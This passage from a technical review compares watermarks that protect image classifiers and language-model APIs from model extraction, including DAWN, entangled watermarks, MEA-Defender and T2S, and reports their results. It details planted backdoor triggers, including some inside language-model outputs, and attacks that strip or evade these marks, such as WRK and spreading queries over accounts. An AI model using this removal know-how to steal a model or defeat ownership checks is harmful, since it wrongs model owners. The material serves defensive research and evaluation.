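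Whether the watermark survived depended on the network. The large traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 models kept it, with success rates of 73% or more under either technique. Dropout removed the watermark from the small digit classifier, but accuracy never exceeded 53%. The small CIFAR-10 model is more worrying because dropout removed the watermark with little loss of accuracy. Without dropout, its best version had 79% accuracy and a watermark success rate of 92%. With dropout, it had 77% accuracy and a success rate of 25%, well below the 50% threshold.

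Szyller and colleagues reply that the owner could tolerate more mismatches, because a model is unlikely to match many of 250 marked inputs by chance. But DAWN would normally use 109 for a ten-class model. A success rate of 25% is then 27 matches, and by the binomial formula the chance of that many is about 7 in a million for one client's record. This is too weak as evidence when the owner searches a million records. They make a better point about the attacker, who needs correctly labelled test data to know when to stop because accuracy fluctuates a lot under these techniques. Many attackers use the API because they have no such data.

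An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts. Because the hash ignores the account, the combined training set contains the same marks as before, but each account's record holds only some of them. To keep each record long enough for a reliable test, the provider has to raise r in proportion to the number of accounts. Szyller and colleagues calculate that the 256-class model could handle 35 accounts by altering less than 1% of its answers. By the same arithmetic, the digit classifier would have to alter about 15%. They suggest making accounts harder to open, such as by requiring a verified phone number or a credit card.

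Discarding answers at random is a cruder method. Suppose an attacker who wants 100,000 pictures for the large CIFAR-10 copy sends 250,000 and throws away 60% of the answers. DAWN will have marked about 272 of the 250,000, and about 109 of those stay in the training set. The copy then matches around 40% of DAWN's record, so it passes as innocent under the 50% rule. Szyller and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic because attackers are short of data and want to send few queries. That seems doubtful for everyday photographs, since the extra queries would cost $150–300 at the API prices quoted earlier. However, the owner could still catch the copy by calculating the probability of its matches instead of applying a fixed threshold. With ten classes, the probability of at least 109 matches out of 272 by chance is about 10⁻³⁸.

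The attacker has a record of every marked input, because they all came from the attacker's own queries. A rival API could check each incoming image against that record and give a different answer if it finds a match. This check takes about 44 milliseconds for 100,000 images. The owner can prevent exact matches by adding a little noise to the test images. At a moderate noise level, all six copies still had success rates above 50%, and searching for the nearest image instead took more than 7 seconds per query. Faster approximate searches exist, so this delay may not protect the owner for long.

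### A trigger that needs no retraining

DAWN's watermark is a list of particular images. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts a more general backdoor into the answers. Its trigger is a composite image, spliced together from ordinary pictures, and the copy should assign every composite to a secret class chosen by the provider. The more a query resembles the composites, the more the provider shifts its answer towards the secret class. The copy learns this trend and extends it to the composites, even though the attacker never sends one.

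For each query, the system compares the numbers in the target model's last feature layer with those for a stored set of composites, and converts the average squared distance into a similarity s between 0 and 1. It then mixes the model's raw scores with scores that are typical of the secret class:

mixed scores = (1 − s²) × original scores + s² × secret-class scores

The system also replaces the answer outright with the secret class with probability s³. At s = 0.5, the secret class contributes a quarter of the mixed scores, and the chance of a replacement is 12.5%. If the model is at least 95% confident of its original answer, the system squares s first, which lowers these figures to about 6% and 1.6%. This mostly benefits honest customers, whose pictures tend to fit the task.

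The random replacements are meant to preserve the watermark when an attacker keeps only the labels. A single label can carry little information about a watermark, as the analysis of information in labels showed, but the rate of replacements over thousands of queries can still carry the trend. In the published description, however, each replacement is a fresh random draw, so an attacker who sends the same image twice may get two different answers. Taking the draw from a keyed hash, as DAWN does, would presumably make the answers consistent.

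Xu and colleagues ran ten attacks on each of four classifiers, with 50,000 queries per attack. Smoothing, one of several attacks that try to undo a watermark, sends three altered versions of each image and averages the answers. The table gives the average watermark success rate over the ten attacks, followed by the lowest. MEA-Defender, the strongest of the three competitors that train a mark into the model, also uses composite images.

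| Target model | Neural Honeytrace | DAWN | MEA-Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.6% / 36.6% | 43.8% / 6.5% | 41.7% / 11.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.6% / 29.6% | 41.8% / 2.0% | 19.8% / 2.0% |
| 256 object classes | 40.1% / 20.4% | 41.4% / 0.9% | 22.7% / 8.2% |
| 200 bird species | 44.1% / 25.6% | 40.9% / 0.2% | 53.5% / 4.0% |

Neural Honeytrace has the best worst-case result on all four. For the bird images, the formula that Xu and colleagues use gives about 1,180 test queries at a success rate of 25.6% and about 48,000 at MEA-Defender's 4%. Both counts are for a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 tests and a miss rate of one in 100. Their summary table lists half of each query count.

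The comparison with DAWN is less fair than it looks. Xu and colleagues assume that half of all queries come from the attacker, and DAWN's success rate never exceeds 50% in their tests, apparently because the other half of the altered answers went to other people. But DAWN keeps a separate record for each client, so an owner would test only the attacker's record. DAWN's lowest scores all come from the smoothing attack and probably reflect the use of a plain hash, since Xu and colleagues describe their version of DAWN as random label changes and don't mention the coarse description that is supposed to make DAWN treat similar images the same way.

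Neural Honeytrace requires no training, and the provider can change or remove the watermark at any time, but each query takes some extra computation. It also makes copies much less accurate. In the plain attack on the bird classifier, the copy had 42.6% accuracy, compared with 73–74% under the other four methods. The provider's own bird classifier had 80.1% accuracy, about two points less than with the methods that retrain the model.

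Both effects shrink when the attacker has better data. When the attacker queried the CIFAR-10 model with its own training images, the copy's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 89.4%, and watermark success fell from 65.0% to 29.2%. Another attacker used paired examples of true and altered answers to train a network to recover the true ones. This cut watermark success to 11.8%, but the copy was only 64.2% accurate.

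### Marks in text

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried DAWN's idea on text services built on the language model BERT, altering 0.1% of the answers. One service judged whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A copy trained on its answers gave the altered answer to 52.8% of the marked queries after three passes over the training data, and to 87.2% after ten. A copy trained on unaltered answers did so for 2.8%. The watermarked copy's accuracy fell only slightly, from 77.3% after three passes to 76.8% after ten.

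The other service finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. The copy reproduced only 5.7% of the altered answers exactly after three passes, and 74.7% after ten. Its score on ordinary questions, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 86.3 to 84.8 between those points. An attacker who stopped after three passes would therefore have had the better copy, with almost no watermark in it.

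He, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark*, object that a provider who plants wrong answers has to store them for every customer and pay for a huge number of test queries. Storage is the smaller problem, since Szyller and colleagues estimate that a million clients would require at most a few terabytes. At $1 per thousand queries, sending 109 images for each of a million clients would cost more than $100,000, unless the owner first ruled out most clients with a few images each. Szyller and colleagues assume that these queries are free.

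A service that writes text can avoid the problem by leaving a mark in its choice of words. He and colleagues start with a list of common adjectives and a few rarely used synonyms for each. A secret hash picks one word from each group, and the API always uses that word. If the hash picks "outstanding" from the group containing "great", the API replaces "great" with "outstanding" in its translations. To test a suspect model, the owner counts how often it uses the chosen words. With two synonyms per adjective, He and colleagues expect a model that wasn't copied from the API to use the chosen word a third of the time. The watermark is a general pattern of word choice rather than a backdoor, so the owner has no trigger to store.

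In German–English translation, the copy used the chosen word 92% of the time, and the p-value over 200 test sentences was below 10⁻⁸. Translation quality, measured by BLEU, dropped only from 30.3 to 30.1, although the substitutions sometimes produced ungrammatical phrases like "a outstanding deal". The test still worked when only 10% of the copy's training data came from the API.

The p-values depend on the assumption that innocent models choose among synonyms at random, but neither people nor models do. If the hash keeps "great", almost every model will match. Later tests suggest that this is a serious flaw. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to models that solve school mathematics problems. The method wrongly flagged 76–80% of innocent models with five test queries, and nearly all of them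 with 20.

Ma and colleagues' own method returns to using a backdoor. A second language model rewrites 10% of the target model's written reasoning to include a statement of the form "trigger = target", where both parts are arbitrary words. The final answers stay correct. With 20 test queries, the owner detected the mark in 99–100% of trials on three different copies, with false alarms in at most 2%. With five queries, detection fell to 55% for one of the copies. Deleting the words around every equals sign before training did not remove the mark and made the copies considerably less accurate.

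Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, went back to word choice but with sounder statistics. A secret key and the two preceding tokens (words or parts of words) split the vocabulary into two random halves, and the API favours one half, the "green" one. As with the keyed random labels described earlier, an unrelated model's habits don't matter, and it should give green tokens an average probability of 0.5. If a suspect's average over n contexts is g, the p-value is at most

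exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

For example, an average of 0.55 over 2,000 contexts gives e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. They improve on earlier schemes of this kind by using a small stand-in for the copy to find the green tokens the copy is most likely to learn. At the same answer quality on mathematics problems, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01, which is still weak evidence for an accusation. A stronger mark greatly reduced quality. In one of their settings, the target solved only 52% of the problems, while Ma and colleagues measured 88.8% for the same model without a mark in a similar test.

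*Asking Back* (2026) uses a conversational behaviour as the watermark. Hidden instructions make the target model end some of its replies with a follow-up question, and copies trained on those replies learn to do the same. A language model then looks for this behaviour in the suspect model's replies. The researchers compared the language model's judgements with human ones.

### What honest customers pay

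Because of the loss in quality, Xu, Robey and colleagues suggest marking only the answers to clients who look like attackers. Other clients would get unmarked answers, but the provider would first have to recognise the attackers. *Let Them Steal* (2026) reports that even detectors built for this purpose can miss an attacker who splits the queries over many sessions.

For every user, DAWN alters one in about 3,700 answers from the 256-class object classifier and one in 235 from the digit classifier. This hardly matters in photo tagging, because the object classifier is already wrong about a quarter of the time and nobody would notice another 0.027%.

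In medicine, however, the features that hide the watermarks from an attacker also stop a doctor from catching a wrong answer. The altered answer has the same confident scores as a correct one. If the doctor has doubts and submits the scan again, the API will return the same answer, and with the coarse description switched on, it will probably do so for a slightly different crop too.

Medical classifiers may also need more marks than the ones in these experiments, because many of them have only two classes (such as "tumour" and "no tumour"). An innocent model matches half of the altered answers by chance, so the threshold has to be well above 50%. If the owner requires 70% and keeps the same false-alarm target, the binomial formula gives roughly 670 marked inputs. In an attack with 100,000 queries, the owner would have to alter the answer for about one scan in 150, and with two classes the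 altered answer is always the opposite diagnosis.

Szyller and colleagues give medical imaging as an example of where DAWN should work best, because patients' scans are private and an attacker can't easily get enough of them to remove the watermark by training.

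## Experiments with watermarks trained into the served model

With model marking, a copy must learn the backdoor from the target's answers to ordinary inputs. Ordinary backdoors tend to get lost this way, so the methods below change how the provider trains the target. Every copy carries the same watermark, so the provider can't use a match to identify the customer who made the copy, as it can with DAWN's records. But the provider has only one watermark to test, so it doesn't have to allow for a million chances of a false match.

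### Entangled watermark embedding

Jia and colleagues call their method entangled watermark embedding. The provider first picks a source class and a secret class (the "target class" in the paper) that a normal model would rarely confuse. In one example, the watermarked model should classify a handwritten 3 with a small white square as a 5. The source images can also come from another dataset, such as digits used as triggers in a clothing classifier. For recordings of spoken words, the trigger can be an eighth of a second of pure tone.

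Next, the provider computes how strongly a change in each pixel would affect the entanglement loss described below, and places the trigger where the effect is greatest. The provider can then adjust the marked images slightly. Most of these adjustments lower a separate, unmarked model's confidence in the secret class, which guards against false matches, and the rest make entanglement easier.

The entanglement loss is the soft nearest neighbour loss. It takes N points, which are one layer's representations of some marked images and some ordinary images of the secret class. Each point xᵢ belongs to one of these two groups, and the loss is

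SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log(Aᵢ / Bᵢ)

Here Bᵢ is the sum of e^(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) over all the other points xₖ, and Aᵢ is the same sum over only the other points in xᵢ's group. ‖xᵢ − xₖ‖ is the distance between xᵢ and xₖ, and the temperature T determines how much distant points count.

Suppose there are two marked points at one spot, two secret-class points at another spot 3 units away, and T = 1. Then every Aᵢ is 1 and every Bᵢ is 1 + 2e⁻⁹, so the loss is about 0.0002. If all four points are at the same spot, Aᵢ is still 1 but Bᵢ is 3, and the loss is log 3, or about 1.10. A high value therefore means that the layer mixes the two groups. The provider wants this, so the loss enters the training objective with a minus sign:

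L = L_CE − κ Σₗ SNNLₗ

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, SNNLₗ is the entanglement loss at layer l, and κ is its weight. Each layer has its own temperature, which training adjusts along with the model. A larger κ makes the watermark more likely to survive and the model less accurate.

Training alternates between r batches of ordinary data, with κ set to 0, and one batch that combines marked images with images of the secret class, all labelled as the secret class, with κ above 0. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, copying could remove the watermark when r was above 3, and accuracy fell sharply when r was below 1. The provider trains on 1.5 to 2 times as much data as it would without the watermark.

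In the original tests of entangled watermarks, the attacker knew the target's architecture and used the target's training images as queries. The baseline was a backdoor trained with cross-entropy alone. After subtracting an unmarked model's success rate, the watermark success rate in copies averaged 38.4% for entangled watermarks and 5.8% for the baseline over six combinations of dataset and network. The rates were 65.7% and 0.3% for handwritten digits, and 18.7% and 7.8% for CIFAR-10. The entangled targets were on average 0.81 percentage points less accurate than the baseline targets, but the loss was 3.3 points for a ResNet clothing classifier.

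Jia and colleagues conclude that fewer than 100 queries are enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence. Providers using that standard would accuse one in 20 innocent models, so those who test many rivals would need more queries.

ResNets, which are very common in image recognition, add each block's input to its output. Jia and colleagues found that this makes marked and ordinary images harder to entangle, so they switched to source images from outside the task for these networks. The CIFAR-10 target itself still gave the secret answer on only 25.7% of marked images (again after subtraction).

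### Margins around single images

*Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses 100 ordinary images with random wrong labels as the watermark, with no trigger pattern. A model trained on them in the usual way learns all 100 as isolated exceptions, close to the boundary with the correct class. In one test, such a model gave the assigned wrong label for every image, but a copy of the model did so for none of them.

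Kim and colleagues make each exception occupy more space. For a marked image x with secret label y′, the provider searches for the small change δ that most increases the loss, and trains the model to answer y′ even there. The watermark's share of the loss is the average over the marked images of

max ℓ(h(x + δ), y′), with no pixel changed by more than ε

where h is the model and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. On CIFAR-10, ε was 5 of the 255 brightness steps, and the search took five steps. Because a copy imitates the target's boundaries, it should reproduce at least part of the enlarged region. Kim and colleagues measured this margin and found that copies trained on full scores kept about 40% of it.

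Those copies gave the secret label for 82.0% of the marked images. The rate was 51.3% when the attacker received only labels, 72.7% when the attacker also trained on correct labels, and 32.0% when the copy had a different architecture. Even 32 matches out of 100 would be strong evidence. Because the secret labels are random, an unrelated model matches each one with probability at most 1/9, regardless of which labels it tends to predict. By the binomial formula, 32 or more matches would happen by chance about twice in 100 million tests.

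The watermarked target was much less accurate, at 87.8%, than a model with the same kind of marked images but no enlarged margins, which reached 93.1%. The copies were also more accurate than the target, at 91.2% to 93.1%.

### MEA-Defender's combined images

In *MEA-Defender*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024) build each marked image from two ordinary ones. For example, the provider crops a picture of a car, pastes it onto a picture of an airplane in a fixed arrangement, and trains the model to classify the result as a bird. The marked image contains only content that would also appear in an attacker's ordinary queries.

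Training combines four losses:

- The utility loss keeps the model accurate on ordinary images.
- The verification loss makes it assign the combined images to the secret class.
- The combination loss keeps the outputs for combined images close to the outputs for both source classes, so that the watermark stays within the range of outputs the attacker sees.
- The evasion loss makes the model give one of the two true labels when someone combines the same classes in any other way.

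These aims conflict because the model must classify an image as a bird while producing outputs similar to those for airplanes and cars. A multi-task learning algorithm therefore sets the loss weights automatically.

Lv and colleagues tested the losses separately on CIFAR-10. With the verification loss but no combination loss, the target model's success rate was 80.8% and its copy's was 27.0%. With both losses, the rates were 100% and 76.2%. Without the evasion loss, the target model classified 51.7% of differently combined airplane–car images as birds, which might have revealed the watermark. The evasion loss reduced this to 5.3%.

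Copies of supervised models for images, text and speech had an average watermark success rate of 82.8%, well above the 30% that Lv and colleagues require for a claim. When they varied the architectures of the target and the copy, the rate ranged from 55% to 76%. In all these experiments, the attacker received full scores from the API. Lv and colleagues report that the watermark does not survive when the API returns only labels, because labels reveal much less about the boundaries between classes. This is a serious weakness, because a provider might well withhold the scores to make copying harder, and an attacker who suspects a watermark can ignore them. DAWN's wrong answers still reach an attacker who uses only the labels.

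### The methods on the same classifier

Xiao and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, whose accuracy without a watermark was 93.6%. They also included Blend, an older backdoor that mixes a pattern into the image. Both attacks they used, MExMI and ActiveThief, choose 25,000 queries from a pool of task images and unrelated ImageNet pictures.

| Watermark | Accuracy lost by target | Success in target | Success in copy, MExMI | Success in copy, ActiveThief | Success in unmarked model |
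|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 1.6 points | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 17.5% |
| Margin-based | 19.8 points | 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| MEA-Defender | 7.6 points | 96.5% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 1.0% |
| Blend | 0.0 points | 99.9% | 43.0% | 39.4% | 1.5% |

The entangled watermark and MEA-Defender both transferred almost completely to the copies. MEA-Defender had the lower success rate in unmarked models, but few providers would accept its 7.6-point loss of accuracy. The entangled watermark's 1.6-point loss is also large, since it means about 16 more mistakes per thousand answers. DAWN altered about one answer per thousand for its large CIFAR-10 model. Blend did not reduce accuracy, and its success rate was still far higher in the copies than in unmarked models, so an ordinary backdoor does not always disappear during extraction.

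The margin-based watermark did much worse here than in its own paper, but this result is probably a poor guide to what the method can do. Xiao and colleagues used only 10 marked images, so the 10% in the table is a single match. They describe this as the original setting, but Kim and colleagues used 100 images. Xiao and colleagues also attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to a conflict with data augmentation, the usual practice of training on shifted and flipped versions of each image.

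The ranking also depends on the dataset. On ImageNette, which has ten classes of larger images, the success rate in copied models was about 60% for the entangled watermark and 68–73% for MEA-Defender. The margin-based watermark did not survive extraction.

### Why results for the same watermark differ so much

The entangled watermark survived at an average rate of 38% in the original paper and at over 99% in Xiao and colleagues' test. Part of the difference comes from how the rates were calculated. The 38% is an average over six settings, and the rate for CIFAR-10 was 18.7%. Jia and colleagues also subtracted the unmarked model's success rate. Subtracting 17.5 percentage points from Xiao and colleagues' figures leaves about 82%, still more than four times the original paper's rate for CIFAR-10.

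Two other teams ran the method on CIFAR-10: Kim and colleagues, and Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who used it as a baseline for their own watermark in *T2S*.

| Study | Success in target | Success in copy | Attacker's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues (after subtraction) | 25.7% | 18.7% | Target's training images |
| Kim and colleagues | 26.9% | 51.0% | Target's training images |
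| Mei and colleagues | 100% | 15.0% | Target's training images |
| Mei and colleagues | 100% | 87.4% | 20 million synthetic images |
| Xiao and colleagues | 99.9% | 99.3–99.7% | 25,000 task and ImageNet pictures |

In the original test, the target had hardly learned the watermark, so a copy could inherit little of it. But even a well-learned watermark does not ensure that a copy inherits it. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, the watermark had a success rate of 100% on the target and only 15% on its copy.

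The attacker's choice of query images seems to matter a lot. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, the rate rose from 15.0% to 87.4% when the attacker used synthetic images instead of the target's training images, although the two attacks also differ in other ways. Xiao and colleagues' attackers also had unrelated pictures in their query pool. Pictures that fit none of the classes may reveal more of what the model has learned besides its task.

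The marked images probably differed too. Unmarked models assigned 17.5% of them to the secret class in Xiao and colleagues' test and none in Mei and colleagues'. Images that already look somewhat like the secret class should be easier for a copy to learn. Similarly, Jia and colleagues found that watermarks on Fashion-MNIST survived better when the source and secret classes looked alike, though they saw no clear trend for spoken words.

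None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes. Oddly, Kim and colleagues' copied models gave the watermark response more often than the target model did.

The comparison in the MEA-Defender paper adds little. Its figures for the entangled watermark, both in the target model and in a copy with the same architecture, match those published by Jia and colleagues to two decimals, so Lv and colleagues probably took them from there. They then compared these subtracted rates with unsubtracted rates for their own method.

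### Rehearsing the theft during training

With T2S (short for "Tuning to Survive"), a method by Mei and colleagues, the provider simulates model extraction before releasing the model. The provider trains a simulated copy alongside the target model, checks how well the copy has learned the watermark, and adjusts the target accordingly. SSW, an earlier method from 2023, also used a simulated copy, but it adjusted the trigger images and improved the target through them. T2S keeps the trigger images fixed and adjusts the target directly.

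The provider starts with two trained models. The target, with weights θ_T, has already learned the task and the watermark in the usual way. The simulated copy, with weights θ_S, has learned only the task. The provider then repeats three steps:

1. The simulated copy takes one training step towards the target's answers on a batch of ordinary images. If L_copy measures the difference between the two models' probabilities and λ is the step size, the copy's new weights are θ_S′ = θ_S − λ ∂L_copy/∂θ_S.
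2. The provider gives the updated copy some trigger images and measures its error on the secret labels, L_mark.
3. The provider changes the target's weights to reduce this error while keeping the target accurate: θ_T ← θ_T − μ(∂L_mark/∂θ_T + α ∂L_task/∂θ_T). Here μ is the step size, L_task is the target's own error on ordinary images, and α is the weight given to accuracy.

The third step is possible because the copy's new weights depend on the target's answers. By the chain rule,

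∂L_mark/∂θ_T = (∂L_mark/∂θ_S′) × (∂θ_S′/∂θ_T)

Suppose the copy has a single weight, which determines its output on both ordinary and trigger images, and each training step moves that weight a tenth of the way towards the target's output on ordinary images. Raising the target's output by 0.1 then makes the copy's weight 0.01 higher after the step, which also changes the copy's output on trigger images. With millions of weights, the same calculation finds small changes in the target's outputs on ordinary images that push a copy towards the secret labels.

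The last factor is the derivative of a step that already contains a derivative, so it takes a lot of computation. On a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 425 seconds and 4.9 GB, or 137 seconds and 17.6 GB with larger batches. A few passes are enough, because the provider rehearses only after normal training. When Mei and colleagues rehearsed from the start of training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stalled at 36%.

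For CIFAR-10, the trigger images were 500 pictures of trucks with an added pattern, and the secret label was "frog". Mei and colleagues designed the pattern to increase an unmarked model's confidence in the label "truck", so such a model is unlikely to output "frog".

### Results for T2S

Mei and colleagues tested T2S on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They compared it with the entangled watermark, two versions of SSW, and the older stamped-image watermark by Zhang, Gu and colleagues. They mainly used the attack from *Knockoff Nets*, with 50,000 queries on the two CIFAR sets. The table lists the watermark success rate first for copies trained on full scores, then for copies trained on labels alone. The SSW results are for the version trained from scratch, which usually did better than the other.

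| Watermark | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped image | 1.2% / 0.0% | 34.7% / 0.0% | 1.1% / 0.0% |
| Entangled | 15.0% / 0.6% | 50.8% / 3.6% | 43.8% / 10.4% |
| SSW | 89.6% / 72.4% | 92.7% / 34.8% | 89.3% / 88.0% |
| T2S | 99.9% / 97.6% | 95.4% / 68.7% | 93.9% / 90.4% |

T2S has the highest rate in every column, and its lead is largest on the CIFAR datasets when the attacker gets only labels. The target model lost about half a percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and less on the other two datasets. Unmarked models gave the secret answer for at most 0.32% of the trigger images on average.

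The rehearsal seems to be responsible for the watermarks' high success rates in copies. On CIFAR-10, the truck-and-pattern watermark's success rate in copies was 3.7% without the rehearsal and 99.9% with it. The rate rose from 31.3% to 99.7% for a watermark made of combined images like MEA-Defender's, and from 52.3% to 94.5% for one made of images from outside the task.

T2S also worked with almost any pair of classes. Its success rate in copies averaged 99.3% over all pairs in CIFAR-10. The lowest rate was 78%, for cats labelled as dogs, two of the most similar classes in the set. Jia and colleagues found the opposite for clothing.

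The lead over the entangled watermark is less certain than it looks in the table, because Xiao and colleagues measured over 99% for that method under other conditions. Mei and colleagues left out MEA-Defender because they could not reproduce its results reliably. They say its paper reports success rates of both 84.4% and 71.1% on CIFAR-10 under identical conditions. Those figures come from different networks, but the paper also gives 76.2% for the network that scored 84.4%, so the concern is reasonable.

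### How far the T2S experiments reach

Mei and colleagues call the main attack the worst case because the attacker knows so much, but it closely resembles the extraction simulated during the target's training. In both, the copy has the target's architecture and learns to match the target's probabilities on the target's training images.

Mei and colleagues varied the attack. Queries from other image collections made no real difference, while copies built as vision transformers, a different kind of network, had success rates of 80.5% and 85.2%. The success rate dropped most when a smaller network learned from correct labels as well as the target's scores, averaging 73.9% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs. They present this as a test of compressing the target, but an attacker with some labelled data could do the same.

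Attacks that the designers did not consider could weaken a watermark more. MEA-Defender's own paper reports watermark success rates of 84% to 98% for copies of its main CIFAR-10 classifier, but the average was 41.7% across the ten attacks in the comparison with Neural Honeytrace. No similar comparison has included T2S yet.

The experiments also used small images and modest classifiers. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and the Tiny-ImageNet target model was right only half the time. The rehearsal would need more memory for larger models, and Mei and colleagues recommend the method for models of moderate size, such as those that run on edge devices.

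The evidence on false accusations is even more limited. The unmarked models had the same training data and architecture as the target, whereas a real competitor would have its own data and probably a different network. Mei and colleagues ran each experiment five times, which suggests five unmarked models per setting. Even if an ownership test would flag none of the five, it could still wrongly flag up to 45% of innocent models, at 95% confidence. More trigger images would not solve this, because they all share one pattern and one secret label.

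## Tests of watermark removal and of false ownership claims

A thief who has trained a copy of a model has its weights and can change them before putting the copy online, which can remove a watermark that survived the copying. An accuser may also be dishonest and present evidence against a competitor who copied nothing. Researchers have evaluated ownership tests against both attacks.

### Early removal tests

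Adi and colleagues argued in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* that a backdoor is hard to remove without knowing the secret inputs. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, attacked this scheme and two others from the same period. The three schemes used a logo, a fixed noise pattern and a set of abstract images as their marks.

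Shafieinejad and colleagues first tested an attacker who had public images and the marked model's outputs, but no weights, training data or secret inputs. They report that this attacker removed the watermarks completely and preserved the model's performance, using about as much computation as it takes to train a network. The attack is modelled on extraction, so the result fits the earlier finding that ordinary backdoors tend to be lost when a model is copied. A second attacker, who also had the weights, was much faster and ended up with a more accurate model. The researchers also built a test that distinguishes marked networks from unmarked ones, which a thief could use to check whether there was a watermark to remove.

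None of these watermarks was designed to survive extraction. According to Xiao and colleagues, a systematic study by Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed that extraction could remove the watermarks of that time.

Szyller and colleagues, who designed DAWN, ran their own removal tests. They tried making a second copy from the first, fine-tuning the first copy (training it further) and pruning it (setting some of its weights to zero). For the three large models, the opponent had the first copy and another 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy followed by watermark success rate.

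| Target model | First copy, accuracy | Second copy | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, large | 97.7% | 97.3% / 17.6% | 97.2% / 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 88.4% | 84.9% / 11.9% | 84.9% / 16.8% |
| 256 object classes, large | 72.0% | 71.0% / 9.7% | 70.8% / 22.6% |

Every result is far below DAWN's 50% threshold. Szyller and colleagues stress that a second extraction increases the loss of accuracy by 20–80%, but for the object classifier the 39% increase amounts to one percentage point. The small models lost much more accuracy, with second copies only 30–49% accurate, because the attacker in those tests had few natural images. Szyller and colleagues accept that DAWN can't protect against an attacker with unlimited natural data, yet they count the watermark as unremovable in their closing list of requirements.

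Calculating probabilities again works better than the 50% rule. The percentages for the object classifier are consistent with 31 marked inputs, of which the fine-tuned copy would have matched seven. With 256 classes, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 3 in 100 billion for that many matches by chance, or 1 in 30,000 after allowing for a million clients. The second copy matched only three, which has a probability of about 1 in 4,000 for a single client. That is too high to be useful evidence in a search of a million records.

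In Szyller and colleagues' tests, one pruned copy of the large traffic-sign classifier kept 97.4% accuracy while its watermark success rate fell to 33.3%. The 50% rule would not identify it as stolen, although the probability of so many chance matches is about 10⁻¹⁵. Most of their other copies fit their conclusion that pruning removes the watermark only by ruining the model.

### An attack designed for entangled watermarks

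Xiao and colleagues suspected that later watermarks looked durable because the removal methods were poorly suited to those watermarks. These methods try to reconstruct the trigger, delete the neurons that respond to it, or retrain the model until the watermark is gone. All three become harder when the watermark shares its representations with the ordinary task.

The WRK attack uses a weakness that the watermarks share. The owner alters an ordinary image and gives the altered version a different label, so a class boundary has to run between the two versions. WRK disturbs the model's decisions in the regions where such boundaries probably lie, without knowing the trigger. The attacker has the model's weights and a small set of labelled images, equal to 5% of the original training set for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNette.

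Xiao and colleagues compared WRK with eight older methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives watermark success rates for WRK and for FST, one of the strongest of the eight.

| Watermark | Target, no removal | Target, FST | Target, WRK | Copy, no removal | Copy, FST | Copy, WRK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 99.9% | 23.6% | 8.8% | 99.7% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| Margin-based | 100% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
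| MEA-Defender | 96.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 99.2% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Blend | 99.9% | 57.5% | 9.8% | 39.4% | 14.2% | 2.8% |

None of the older methods removed every mark from the target models. WRK cut all four success rates by at least 88.79 percentage points, according to the abstract, and lowered no target's accuracy by more than 1.15 points. The 88.79-point figure applies only to CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, MEA-Defender's success rate started lower and fell by 76 points, to 3.6%.

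The targets, however, are models that a thief would have to steal as files. On copies made through an API, FST did about as well as WRK against three of the four watermarks, though it reduced accuracy more. With the entangled watermark, accuracy fell by 1.9 points under FST and 0.6 under WRK. Thieves may therefore have had an adequate tool before WRK existed. The paper's introduction says that eight earlier methods fail against entangled watermarks, which is too strong a claim for copies made through an API.

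Xiao and colleagues also write that WRK pushes every success rate below that of an unmarked model. This is true of the entangled and margin-based watermarks, but not of MEA-Defender or Blend. MEA-Defender's success rate was 7.6% in the attacked target and 1.0% in unmarked models, and Blend's was 9.8% and 1.5%. An owner who had measured enough unmarked models might notice the difference, but 7.6% is far below the 30% that MEA-Defender's designers require for a claim.

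### Class-feature watermarks

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is the class-feature watermark, which uses a made-up class instead of altered images. The owner collects pictures of several things that the model was never meant to recognise and trains it to give them all the same label. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used 150 pictures from ten CIFAR-100 classes. Because no picture has both an original and an altered version, WRK has no boundary between the two to disturb. An independent model should give the pictures many different labels, because they have little in common.

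After ordinary training, the owner fine-tunes the model with two extra losses:

L = L_task − λ₁L_sim + λ₂L_spread

L_task keeps the model accurate on both ordinary and watermark pictures. L_sim is the entanglement measure described earlier, but it sums the similarities of the later layers instead of taking the lowest similarity. The minus sign makes training increase L_sim, so that a copy is more likely to learn the watermark.

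L_spread is meant to keep the watermark pictures together when copying or removal distorts the model:

L_spread = (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ |(rᵢ − rⱼ)V|

N is the number of watermark pictures, rᵢ is the representation of picture i in the last hidden layer, and V contains the main directions in which the representations of ordinary pictures vary. If the only such direction is horizontal, two watermark pictures with representations at (3, 1) and (3, 5) add nothing to the loss because they differ only vertically. Two at (1, 3) and (5, 3) are 4 units apart horizontally, so training moves them closer together.

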